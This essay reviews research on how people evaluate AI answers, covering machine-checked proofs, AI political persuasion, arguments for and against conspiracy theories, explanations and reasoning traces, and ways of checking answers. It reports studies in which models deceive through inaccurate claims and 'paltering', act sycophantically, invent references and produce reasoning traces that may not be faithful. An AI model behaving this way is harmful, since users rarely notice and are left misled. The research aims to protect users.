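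The programmer can do better by asking why they hold the belief. For sorting a list by comparing its items, mathematicians have proved that no method can beat n log n in general, so a claim to have done so must be wrong. For the Fourier transform, they had proved the same limit only under restrictions. Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 proof, for example, covered only methods that use no constant larger than one. Otherwise the belief depended mostly on the fact that nobody had found a much faster method in decades, which is good evidence but not proof.

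The programmer also loses little by keeping the old method. For a million measurements, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the saving is at most a factor of four or five. Maier points out that the model leaves out the time a real computer spends moving data, and that the constants may be huge.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves to the reader

According to Sperber and colleagues, a logical proof is believable even when it comes from an untrustworthy source. But readers have to be able to follow the proof, and few could follow OpenAI's 41-page paper. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language for writing out each step so that a small program called the kernel can check it.

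The theory's example assumes that the reader sees for themselves why the conclusion follows. Someone who relies on Lean instead trusts its kernel to check the proof. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so the reader no longer needs to worry about the author's competence, motives or confidence.

The reader still has to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Suppose the definition of a gate accidentally let it add any number of values at once. Each output of a Fourier transform is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so n gates would be enough. Lean would accept a proof of this true but useless theorem. Maier reports that the real statement is short and readable, limits each gate to two values and matches the paper. It doesn't include the paper's further result about multiplying polynomials, so the machine check is no evidence for that result.

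Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends testing AI-generated code for Lean, a proof-checking program, before relying on it. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and in many cases nobody had yet done these tests systematically. A blogger called Ikesan rebuilt the proof of the Fourier result within a day and found no unfinished steps and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard ones. When Ikesan changed the square root in the statement to a cube root, Lean correctly rejected the altered version.

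A proof in Lean may also differ from the one in the accompanying paper. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. The formal proof still establishes the formal statement, so the difference matters mainly to readers who want to learn from the written argument or reuse part of it. The paper also proves that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. People can still compare one short statement with its formal version, and those who only want to know whether the theorem is true don't have to do more than that.

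### When a claim doesn't connect with anything

Most answers don't come with a proof, and many concern subjects the reader hardly knows. Kubsch treats being unable to relate a claim to what one already knows as a warning. The warning is stronger when the reader knows the subject well. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong. An experienced cook might be unable to relate 60% of the wrong answers about cooking to what they know, but only 20% of the right ones. When the cook can't relate an answer, the chance that it is wrong rises to 25%. If the same person asks about tax law and can't relate 90% of the wrong answers or 85% of the right ones, the chance rises only to 10.5%. Beginners are normally puzzled, so their puzzlement is weak evidence that an answer is wrong, but it does mean that the quick check hasn't tested the answer.

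Kubsch recommends three responses to a claim like this, which a reader can try in order.

1. Widen the comparison. Put the claim in plain words, then ask what else would be true if it were right, as with the ball thrown straight up. If the claim contradicts something, ask how well established that belief is.
2. Hold the claim as uncertain. Mark it as unchecked in any notes, and don't build further conclusions on it. A student can write down that gravity may explain the lower bounces without using that idea in the next problem.
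3. Take it to an outside check, such as a textbook or someone who knows the subject, if being wrong would matter enough to justify the effort.

How far people get with the first step depends on what they know. Kubsch describes a physicist who worked with an AI system and finished a calculation in two weeks that would have taken months without it. The physicist knew enough to tell where the system's plausible reasoning needed checking, and could accept the rest. Someone deciding whether to try a diet usually knows much less about the subject, so they will more often have to leave the question open or ask somebody else.

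## Weighing arguments and explanations from an AI system

A user who doesn't know enough to judge an answer can ask the AI system to justify it. According to epistemic vigilance theory, an argument is the most reliable way to persuade a wary hearer, because its premises are supposed to convince them even if they don't trust the speaker.

### When an argument protects the hearer

Barbara's argument that Steve has a girlfriend depended on Steve's visits to New York. Sperber and colleagues also describe a version in which Andy has mentioned the visits himself without seeing what they suggest, and Barbara only points out the connection. Andy then doesn't need to trust her. But if he hears of the visits from her, he has to take her word for them, and if she made them up, sensible reasoning will lead him to a false conclusion.

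An argument therefore removes the need for trust only if the hearer already knows the premises or can check them. Hearers often can check them, because premises tend to be easier to check than conclusions. Andy could more easily ask Steve whether he has been to New York than ask him about a girlfriend. But the hearer has to be able to check the premises as fast as they arrive.

People usually state facts slowly enough for a listener to check them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from AI systems that argued about politics, and about three from champion debaters. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Suppose checking a claim takes a minute and a fifth of the claims are false. In that time, someone who did nothing but check could test all three of the debater's claims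 but only 14 of the AI's 37, and would find about three of its seven false ones.

### Facts as a means of persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Each model had instructions to argue for a particular position using one of eight strategies. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had not had one.

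Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive, and tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than a point. Across strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

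Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
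| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

These figures imply about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and between six and seven in the most persuasive kind.

The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. That was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the whole study, conversations with more inaccurate claims were neither more nor less persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

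### AI against expert persuaders

The 2026 experiments compared AI systems with people who had practice, time to prepare and the chance to win cash prizes. Participants discussed British policies by text, without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinions, compared with a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Preparation | Change in opinion |
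|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Champion debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a tool showing what the AI would have said | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | None | 13.9 points |

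In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage mainly to how much information it can deliver. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and was as persuasive as the coached debaters.

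The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 to 4.6. The coached debaters matched the slowed-down AI with fewer than half as many claims. The limit also changed how much participants had to read and how long they had to think between replies, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

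Participants barely noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

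These results partly qualify Mercier's argument that mass persuasion usually fails. His evidence comes mostly from one-way messages, but in the 2025 study, talking with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

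But the researchers paid people to take part in long political conversations that they might not have had otherwise. The effects also faded among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Political opinions are hard to judge as right or wrong. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion on claims that are mostly poorly supported. Each of 2,724 Americans described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as a plot to kill President Kennedy. GPT-4o then argued for or against it, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

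| Version of GPT-4o | Change after it argued against the theory | Change after it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.7 |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.2 | +4.8 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the model was about equally persuasive whether it argued for or against a conspiracy theory. One participant went from 49% to 99% confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. When the version without safeguards argued for a theory, people rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and their trust in AI rose more than when it argued against one. Participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so they may have enjoyed hearing support for them.

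With the safeguards removed, the true side did have one advantage: arguments against a theory changed belief by 40 points or more in 16% of people, compared with 8% for arguments in favor of a theory.

Telling the model to be accurate weakened its case for conspiracy theories but hardly affected its case against them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really do so. Often it began by supporting the theory and ended by arguing against it as it set out accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. Even when the model kept arguing for the theory, it was 67% less effective than the standard version.

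The model could still mislead people with true statements, as a car seller does by mentioning the new tyres and leaving out the missing service history. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering". When the model was told to promote a theory and be truthful, belief in the theory still rose by 8.2 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations. A reader could have checked every claim in such a conversation, found nothing false and still ended up with a less accurate belief.

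### Open persuasion and warnings

In Sperber and colleagues' example, Barbara is open about what she wants Andy to believe. Someone who doesn't realise that a chatbot is arguing for a position has less reason to examine what it says.

People resist persuasion better if they know exactly what the chatbot is trying to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants read a card before the conversation warning that the chatbot would try to persuade them and quoting its instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. A simple label had little effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning about AI persuasion also helped, in two studies with 3,208 people.

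Information about the source has to give people a reason to doubt an argument before they will scrutinise it more. In *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026), labelling a model with a nationality had no detectable effect on how people debated with it. People noticed the label but didn't argue back more. Their explicit concessions to the AI roughly tripled between the first round and the later ones.

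Being less persuaded is an improvement only if the argument was misleading. Warnings, like general instructions to be careful, can make people distrust good arguments as well as bad ones. On political questions, a smaller change of opinion doesn't show whether the person judged the argument better or merely became more stubborn.

### Explanations and displayed reasoning

Most users encounter AI arguments as explanations of an answer, rather than as attempts to change their politics. Many models also write a "reasoning trace", intermediate text that comes before the answer, and developers often show users a summary of it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites research suggesting that a trace may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, even though it looks like one. Readers are safer treating it as one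 more argument for the answer.

Palod and colleagues tested whether such text helps people who can't solve a problem themselves. They showed each of 125 high school graduates eight AI answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
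|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers, right or wrong, and that only arguments both for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, which is an improvement. Summaries slightly raised acceptance of right answers and slightly lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

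People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against, but they still accepted nearly half of them. The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance, because each version had only 25 participants, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them.

Participants also treated a trace they found helpful as strong evidence that the answer was right, when it was only slight evidence. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. About 45% of the answers with helpful traces were wrong, compared with 56% of the others (both calculated from the published figures).

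Other experiments have also found that explanations often make people more likely to accept an AI system's answers. In a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the system gave sources or its explanation was inconsistent. An inconsistency gives readers something specific to object to, even if they don't know the subject.

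In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied which flaws people notice in an explanation. Each of 800 participants saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and an AI system's moral judgement with its reasoning. In some cases, the researchers had removed a necessary step from the reasoning, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

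Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations. A missing step is hard to notice because nothing in the text contradicts what the reader knows. Some of the missing steps may also have seemed too obvious to state.

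In a study of reasoning from six AI models, missing steps were the most common flaw, appearing in roughly 56 to 68% of explanations. They were also the flaw that AI models had the most trouble finding. A prompt aimed at missing steps raised detection to 90%, but it also produced false alarms on half of the sound explanations.

Confident wording made errors harder to spot. Participants reported an error 40.5% of the time when the reasoning sounded confident and 50.4% when it sounded hesitant, counting sound and flawed explanations together. Those who missed an error agreed with the AI's judgement almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning (4.08 versus 4.21 on a seven-point scale). They may also have missed the error because they already agreed with the judgement and so had less reason to look for mistakes. Moral judgements often have no agreed answer, so people may judge explanations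 better in subjects where they can test the result.

### Whether responding to reasons still protects people

One reading of this research is that people respond to reasons much as the theory predicts, so accurate AI systems will improve their beliefs. *Just the Facts* (2026) supports this reading. It tested several versions of a conversation in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories. When the AI gave relevant facts and counterarguments but was not told to persuade, belief in the theories still fell by 11.6 points. At least half of the original effect very probably remained when the AI's replies were about half as long, or when people were told that it would try to persuade them. Belief fell much less only when the AI was told to avoid evidence and reasoned counterarguments.

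The announcement may still have weakened the effect. The estimated loss was 1.8 points, with a margin of error from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of 2.5. This result is compatible with the political studies in which warnings helped.

Costello and colleagues also found that a correction could reverse false beliefs formed in an AI conversation. After the version without safeguards had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and another AI corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Among participants who had talked to the standard model, belief fell by 14.6 points, also ending below its starting level.

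This is good evidence that people could still be corrected after the first conversation. It is weaker evidence that truth has an advantage, because the correction came last and with a notice that the earlier AI had been deceptive. People may have followed the better evidence, or they may have stopped trusting a source that the researchers had just discredited. Outside an experiment, there may be nobody to tell them that they need a correction.

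The other reading is that an argument's persuasiveness no longer indicates whether it is true, so responding to reasons no longer protects people from being misled. GPT-4o's equal success in arguing for and against a conspiracy theory supports this reading, as does the finding that people hardly noticed how many claims were false. The most persuasive methods in the 2025 study also made models less accurate. A listener who changed their mind in proportion to the number of supporting facts would have changed it most when those facts were least reliable.

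Instructing the AI to be accurate gave arguments against conspiracy theories an advantage, as one would expect if people respond to evidence. But the improvement came from changing what the AI said, and participants had not protected themselves when it was free to mislead them. Even with the instruction, the AI could still choose true facts that supported a false conclusion.

Together, the experiments suggest that people often draw reasonable conclusions from the facts they receive but are bad at noticing when those facts are false or incomplete. An accurate system that presents both sides can improve people's beliefs, but a system instructed to argue for one side can make those beliefs worse, even if the listener follows every step of the argument.

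A long list of supporting facts is fairly good evidence when it comes from a person who would struggle to assemble one for a false conclusion. The AI conversations about conspiracy theories contained about 40 claims on average. If a model can produce an equally plausible list for either side, the length of the list has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't affect the user's estimate. The model's argument may be more informative when nobody has told the model which side to take, although a sycophantic model may take the user's side.

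A user can restore some of the protection by asking for the strongest case on each side and then going through the argument slowly. Few conclusions depend on all the facts offered for them. Suppose a chatbot gives 20 reasons to replace a gas boiler with a heat pump, and the user mainly wants to save money. Many of the reasons, such as how popular heat pumps are in Norway, could be false without changing the decision. The saving depends mostly on the price of electricity compared with gas, how efficiently the pump would run in that house, and the installation cost. The user can check those three and ignore most of the rest. They should also ask what the chatbot left out, such as whether the radiators would need replacing.

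## Making the check, and who should bear the work

Someone who decides to check an answer still has to choose how. They can type "Are you sure?" in two seconds or pay a lawyer for an hour, but the quickest checks tend to rely most on the system being checked.

### What users do with an answer

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from two large collections of chatbot conversations, each exchange being an answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of them, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model labelled 28.7% of these replies as visibly questioning the answer, either by asking for support ("What is your source?") or by disputing it.

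Users questioned answers far more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned over 70% of the answers. This tenth included 14.0% of conversations that began with a request for technical help, 12.4% of those that began with a request for information, and 5.2% of those that began with a request for help with writing.

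The answers often gave users no link to open. Wording that appealed to an outside authority, such as "research" or "experts", appeared in 31.9% of them, but a web address appeared in only 1.33%. The 31.9% is probably too high. A person reviewed a small sample of the answers that the software had flagged for such wording and found it in only about two-thirds of them, which would reduce the figure to about 21%. The 1.33% may be too low, because the stored records don't preserve every link that was on the screen.

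The 28.7% is not the share of answers that people check. The records don't include clicks on links or visits to other websites, so a user who read the source, was satisfied and typed the next question counts as having accepted the answer. A user who found an error elsewhere and never came back isn't counted, because Biswas and Lin left out answers without a reply. But "Are you sure?" counts as questioning, though it only asks the same system again. People also chose to share these conversations, so they may be unusual.

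### How often people follow a wrong answer

Researchers can see more in experiments where they know which answers are wrong. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI system's answer without evaluating it. In their first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting one. When people consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

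People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

"Surrender" is too strong a word for some of this. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people are most tempted to give, so some who agreed with it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Relying on the chatbot was also a sensible choice overall. If people behaved the same way whatever its error rate, they would do better with it than without it until that rate reached about 64%. Shaw and Nave themselves accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy.

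Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied whether people learn to avoid a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 hard two-option questions, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. The last conversation measured how much participants had come to rely on it.

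Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the good assistant 67% of the time and the bad one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the bad one 48% of the time and the good one 38%, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference. Four wrong answers in a row did not deter them, because nobody told them the answers were wrong. Students who tried the questions beforehand got only 47% right, so participants seldom knew enough to notice the errors themselves.

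AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect in an experiment, even when the advice was wrong and the researchers paid participants for accuracy.

In all these experiments, the AI was wrong much more often than current chatbots usually are, so that the researchers could collect enough errors. Participants who expected ordinary accuracy had some reason to accept its answers. The results are good evidence of what people do when they receive a wrong answer, but they don't show how often people end up with one in daily life.

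### From "Are you sure?" to asking an expert

The table lists seven checks, ordered roughly by how much they depend on the model that gave the answer. The costs are approximate.

| Check | Usual cost | What it can catch | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to confirm | Seconds | Slips that the model corrects on a second attempt | It may repeat the error or drop a right answer |
| Ask again in a new conversation | Under a minute | Errors that vary from run to run | Some errors recur every time |
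| Ask a different model | A minute or two | Errors peculiar to the first model | Both models may make the same mistake |
| Open the cited source | A few minutes | Invented references and unsupported claims | The reader may go no further than the title |
| Search independently | Minutes to an hour | Outdated or one-sided sources | The search may lead to pages with the same error |
| Recompute or test | Minutes to hours | Wrong arithmetic and faulty code | The inputs may be wrong or the tests too narrow |
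| Ask an expert | Days, and often a fee | Rules that don't fit the case, and missing facts | The expert may be careless or rely on AI too |

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord can keep £600 of her deposit to repaint the flat after three years. The chatbot answers no, because faded paint is ordinary wear and tear, and cites a court decision. Suppose also that 20 in 100 such answers are wrong. Of these, 4 cite a decision that doesn't exist, 8 cite a real decision that doesn't support the answer, 5 rely on law that has since changed, and 3 overlook a fact about the tenancy.

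She could start by asking the chatbot whether it is sure. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models changed their answers when users challenged them or just repeated the question. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the first one was wrong, especially if the model is sycophantic.

Asking for sources instead can make matters worse. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for their own work. One, working in a new field with little earlier research to cite, asked three times for sources, and the chatbot supplied invented references in correct academic format.

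If the tenant starts a new conversation and gets a different answer, she knows that at least one of the two is wrong. She learns less if the answer is the same, because the model may have repeated a mistake.

A different model provides a somewhat more independent check, though models often share errors. Some computer science students interviewed for *Examining Computer-Science Students' Metacognitive Beliefs and Reported Practices in Verifying AI-Generated Code* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) had one AI model check code that another had written.

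*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) provides some support for checking answers with a second AI system. The researchers gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, then recorded which other websites people visited. Consulting another AI system predicted higher accuracy, while searching the web did not. But the researchers had chosen the chatbot's wrong answers themselves, and a second system is less likely to repeat those than mistakes a model makes on its own. People also chose which sources to consult, so those who used a second AI system may have differed from the others in other ways.

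Next, the tenant can look up the court decision. If she finds it in a legal database, she can rule out the 4 answers that cite invented decisions. Of the remaining 96 answers, 16 (about 17%) are still wrong, so confirming that the decision exists has hardly reduced the risk. If she also reads the relevant passage and it supports the answer, the chance of error falls to 8 in 88, or 9%.

People often stop before that point. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered difficult yes-or-no questions with help from an AI system that was wrong half the time. Four of the eight answers each person saw came with links to real and mostly accurate sources, but 189 people never opened one. When people opened a source, they spent 2.1 minutes on the question instead of 1.1 and got 60.1% right instead of 49.2%.

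When the AI's answer was wrong, 37.0% of those who opened a source got the question right, compared with 24.2% of those who didn't. Most people who opened a good source still gave the wrong answer. If opening the source caused the whole difference, the extra minute corrected about 17% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong. Under the checking rule, if 10% of the AI's answers are wrong, that minute is worth spending only when an error would waste at least about an hour. A more careful reading would take longer but should catch more errors.

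Several of the academics whom Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed had trouble finding a claim in its source. One searched a paper for "mind perception theory", found nothing, and found the passage only after dropping the word "theory". Searching for a single distinctive word is therefore safer than searching for a phrase that the chatbot may have reworded. Checking can also lead people to reject good information, as when another academic discarded a paper because an AI search tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review.

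To check whether the law has changed, the tenant has to look beyond the decision, for example at the government's current guidance on deposits. If the guidance agrees with the chatbot, she can rule out 5 more errors, which leaves 3 in 83, or less than 4%. But searching can also mislead her. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. People with weaker digital skills were especially likely to find unreliable pages. The tenant can reduce this risk by going directly to an official site, and by searching for her question rather than the chatbot's answer.

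If the landlord can charge something for the paint, the tenant can recalculate the amount. Suppose the guidance treats paint as lasting five years. After three years, two-fifths of its value remains, so the charge should be at most £240 rather than the full £600. Recalculating would catch an arithmetic mistake by the chatbot or the landlord, but not a mistake in the five-year figure.

Programmers face the same limit when they test code, because a test covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. In Li and colleagues' survey of 294 students, those who believed that further checking is unnecessary, for example because the code has passed its tests, tended to report less line-by-line checking, less practice without AI and less willingness to keep some tasks away from AI. These are correlations between self-reports, so they don't show that the belief causes the habits.

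An adviser at a tenants' organisation might ask a question that the tenant hadn't thought of, such as whether she had changed the colour of the walls. If she had painted the bedroom dark red, the chatbot's answer about faded paint wouldn't apply to her, even if it stated the law correctly and every earlier check had confirmed that.

Experts can also fail to check what an AI system says. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which Biswas and Lin cite, lawyers submitted decisions invented by an AI system to a federal court, and the court sanctioned them. The lawyers had the training and the databases to look the decisions up. Hiring a lawyer therefore protects a client only if the lawyer checks the AI system's output.

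Even people who do check may not find the error. *Beyond checking* (Wei and Shang, 2026), a review of research on students, describes a study in which 15 students worked on tasks where an older version of ChatGPT had given plausible false answers. Seven got the first task wrong, although they had questioned the chatbot or consulted other sources. With so few students, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 70%. None of the 14 studies Wei and Shang examined closely measured both whether a check had succeeded and whether the person then made the right decision about the answer.

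### Interfaces that help people check

Kim and colleagues tested whether the design of an answer affects how people use it. When the AI added links to sources instead of giving only an answer, people's agreement with its wrong answers fell from 78.2% to 68.2%, and their agreement with its right answers rose from 67.2% to 73.4%. Sources therefore helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, rather than just making them more or less trusting. But these sources were real and relevant, and a link to a poor source might have made an answer seem more credible than it was.

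People also noticed contradictions. One wrong answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't inserted them at random, so the questions may explain part of the difference.

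Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find contradictions and highlight them for the reader. Developers shouldn't simply train models to be more consistent, because a model could then make the same errors without the contradictions that expose them.

Older research suggests two further measures. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues studied "cognitive forcing", which includes making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. According to the summary by Li and colleagues, such measures can reduce acceptance of wrong advice, but the versions people like least may make them think most. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking much easier than doing the task alone. For example, a chatbot could link to the exact paragraph of the court decision instead of to a 40-page document.

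Later experiments, which weren't exact replications of these studies, suggest that neither measure is enough by itself. All the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments committed to an answer before they talked to the assistant, but without feedback the bad assistant still persuaded them about half the time. Because everyone committed first, the experiments can't show whether committing helped. Yazan and colleagues' participants could easily check answers because they could open a search engine whenever they liked, but some never questioned the chatbot. Others checked every answer because they wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for it. How much people checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, and less on the particular answer.

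Feedback helps more. In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for participants without pay or feedback. They also rejected fewer of its right answers (7.8% instead of 12.4%). They were better at telling wrong answers from right ones (their sensitivity, in signal detection theory, was about 1.2 instead of 0.3), while their general readiness to reject answers differed little. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

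The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, but Jones and colleagues' results suggest that feedback matters a great deal. Programmers get feedback whenever they run their code. The tenant may get none, because if she believes the landlord can keep the £600, she will probably pay and never find out she was wrong.

A system might also direct its prompts to the people who need them. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) tested people using a chatbot with plausible errors planted in its answers and a search engine beside it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports that, among that study's 77 participants, those who relied on the chatbot too much often didn't read the task properly and copied whole paragraphs from the answers. Some hesitated over a false claim and then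 accepted it. Software could detect such copying and ask the user to look at the source first.

### The case for a watchful user

Philosophers and educators have argued that users should do much of the work of checking what an AI system says. *Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware"), a philosophy paper, defends a moderate version of this view. It argues that people can trust an AI system, because one kind of trust is simply an unquestioning attitude, although some philosophers think that we can trust only people and merely rely on machines. But no system is designed well enough to make blind trust safe, so users should be ready to suspend their trust when they see signs that the system is unreliable.

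According to *Caveat Usor*, this readiness is different from an active search for such signs, which would be incompatible with trust. The position is close to Sperber and colleagues' picture of a walker in a crowd. It requires little effort from users, who can get on with their work until something seems wrong.

Like every permissive policy, it also fails to protect people from errors that show no sign of trouble. The participants in Jones and colleagues' study who got no feedback may have been ready to doubt the bad assistant, but they had no evidence that it was wrong. Users can make up for this by checking a few answers at random. That counts as an active search, so on this definition they don't fully trust the system. But someone who checks one answer in six can still accept the other five without question and keep most of the convenience of trust.

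Kubsch wants schools to train people to evaluate what AI systems tell them. He argues that nobody can design every system a student will meet, and many commercial systems are built to hold attention rather than to encourage scrutiny. A safe classroom tutor protects students only while they use it, and prompts that make people stop and think disappear when the user switches to another system. Students keep the habit of evaluating claims when they change systems.

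Kubsch considers the objection that this repeats a mistake from earlier debates about digital harms, when individuals had to protect themselves from products that companies had little incentive to fix. He agrees with the diagnosis but replies that schools can't change how companies train their models but can teach students. He regards regulation and education as complements, because regulation can make errors rarer while vigilance determines what happens when one still occurs.

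The argument is strongest for students, who need to evaluate answers to learn. Kubsch cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students whose AI gave them answers did well in practice but worse in a later exam without it. Students whose AI tutor withheld answers avoided that loss but did no better in the exam than students who had never used AI. None of this research measured students' vigilance, so nobody has yet shown that training it would help them catch errors.

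Kubsch also recognises that some users are better able to check than others. If users had to do all the checking, those who know least about the subject would be the least protected, and training in vigilance alone wouldn't give them the knowledge they lack.

### The case for safer systems

A developer can fix a problem once for everybody. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers, of which 2% are wrong. If users spent two minutes checking each answer and caught half of the errors, it would take them about 33,000 hours to catch 10,000 errors. The developer could prevent as many errors by halving the error rate, without any work from users.

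Companies can also do some checks with much less effort than users can. Software can look up whether a court decision exists before the answer appears, so that thousands of tenants don't each have to search for it. The company can show the passage that supports each claim and mark any claim for which it finds no support.

Auditors need to test whether such safeguards work. Biswas and Lin recommend counting claims of authority separately from sources that users can open. If an audit gave credit for both, a company could improve its score by having its chatbot mention "research" more often. Auditors also need to test whether each source supports the claim attached to it, since a real link can lead to an irrelevant page.

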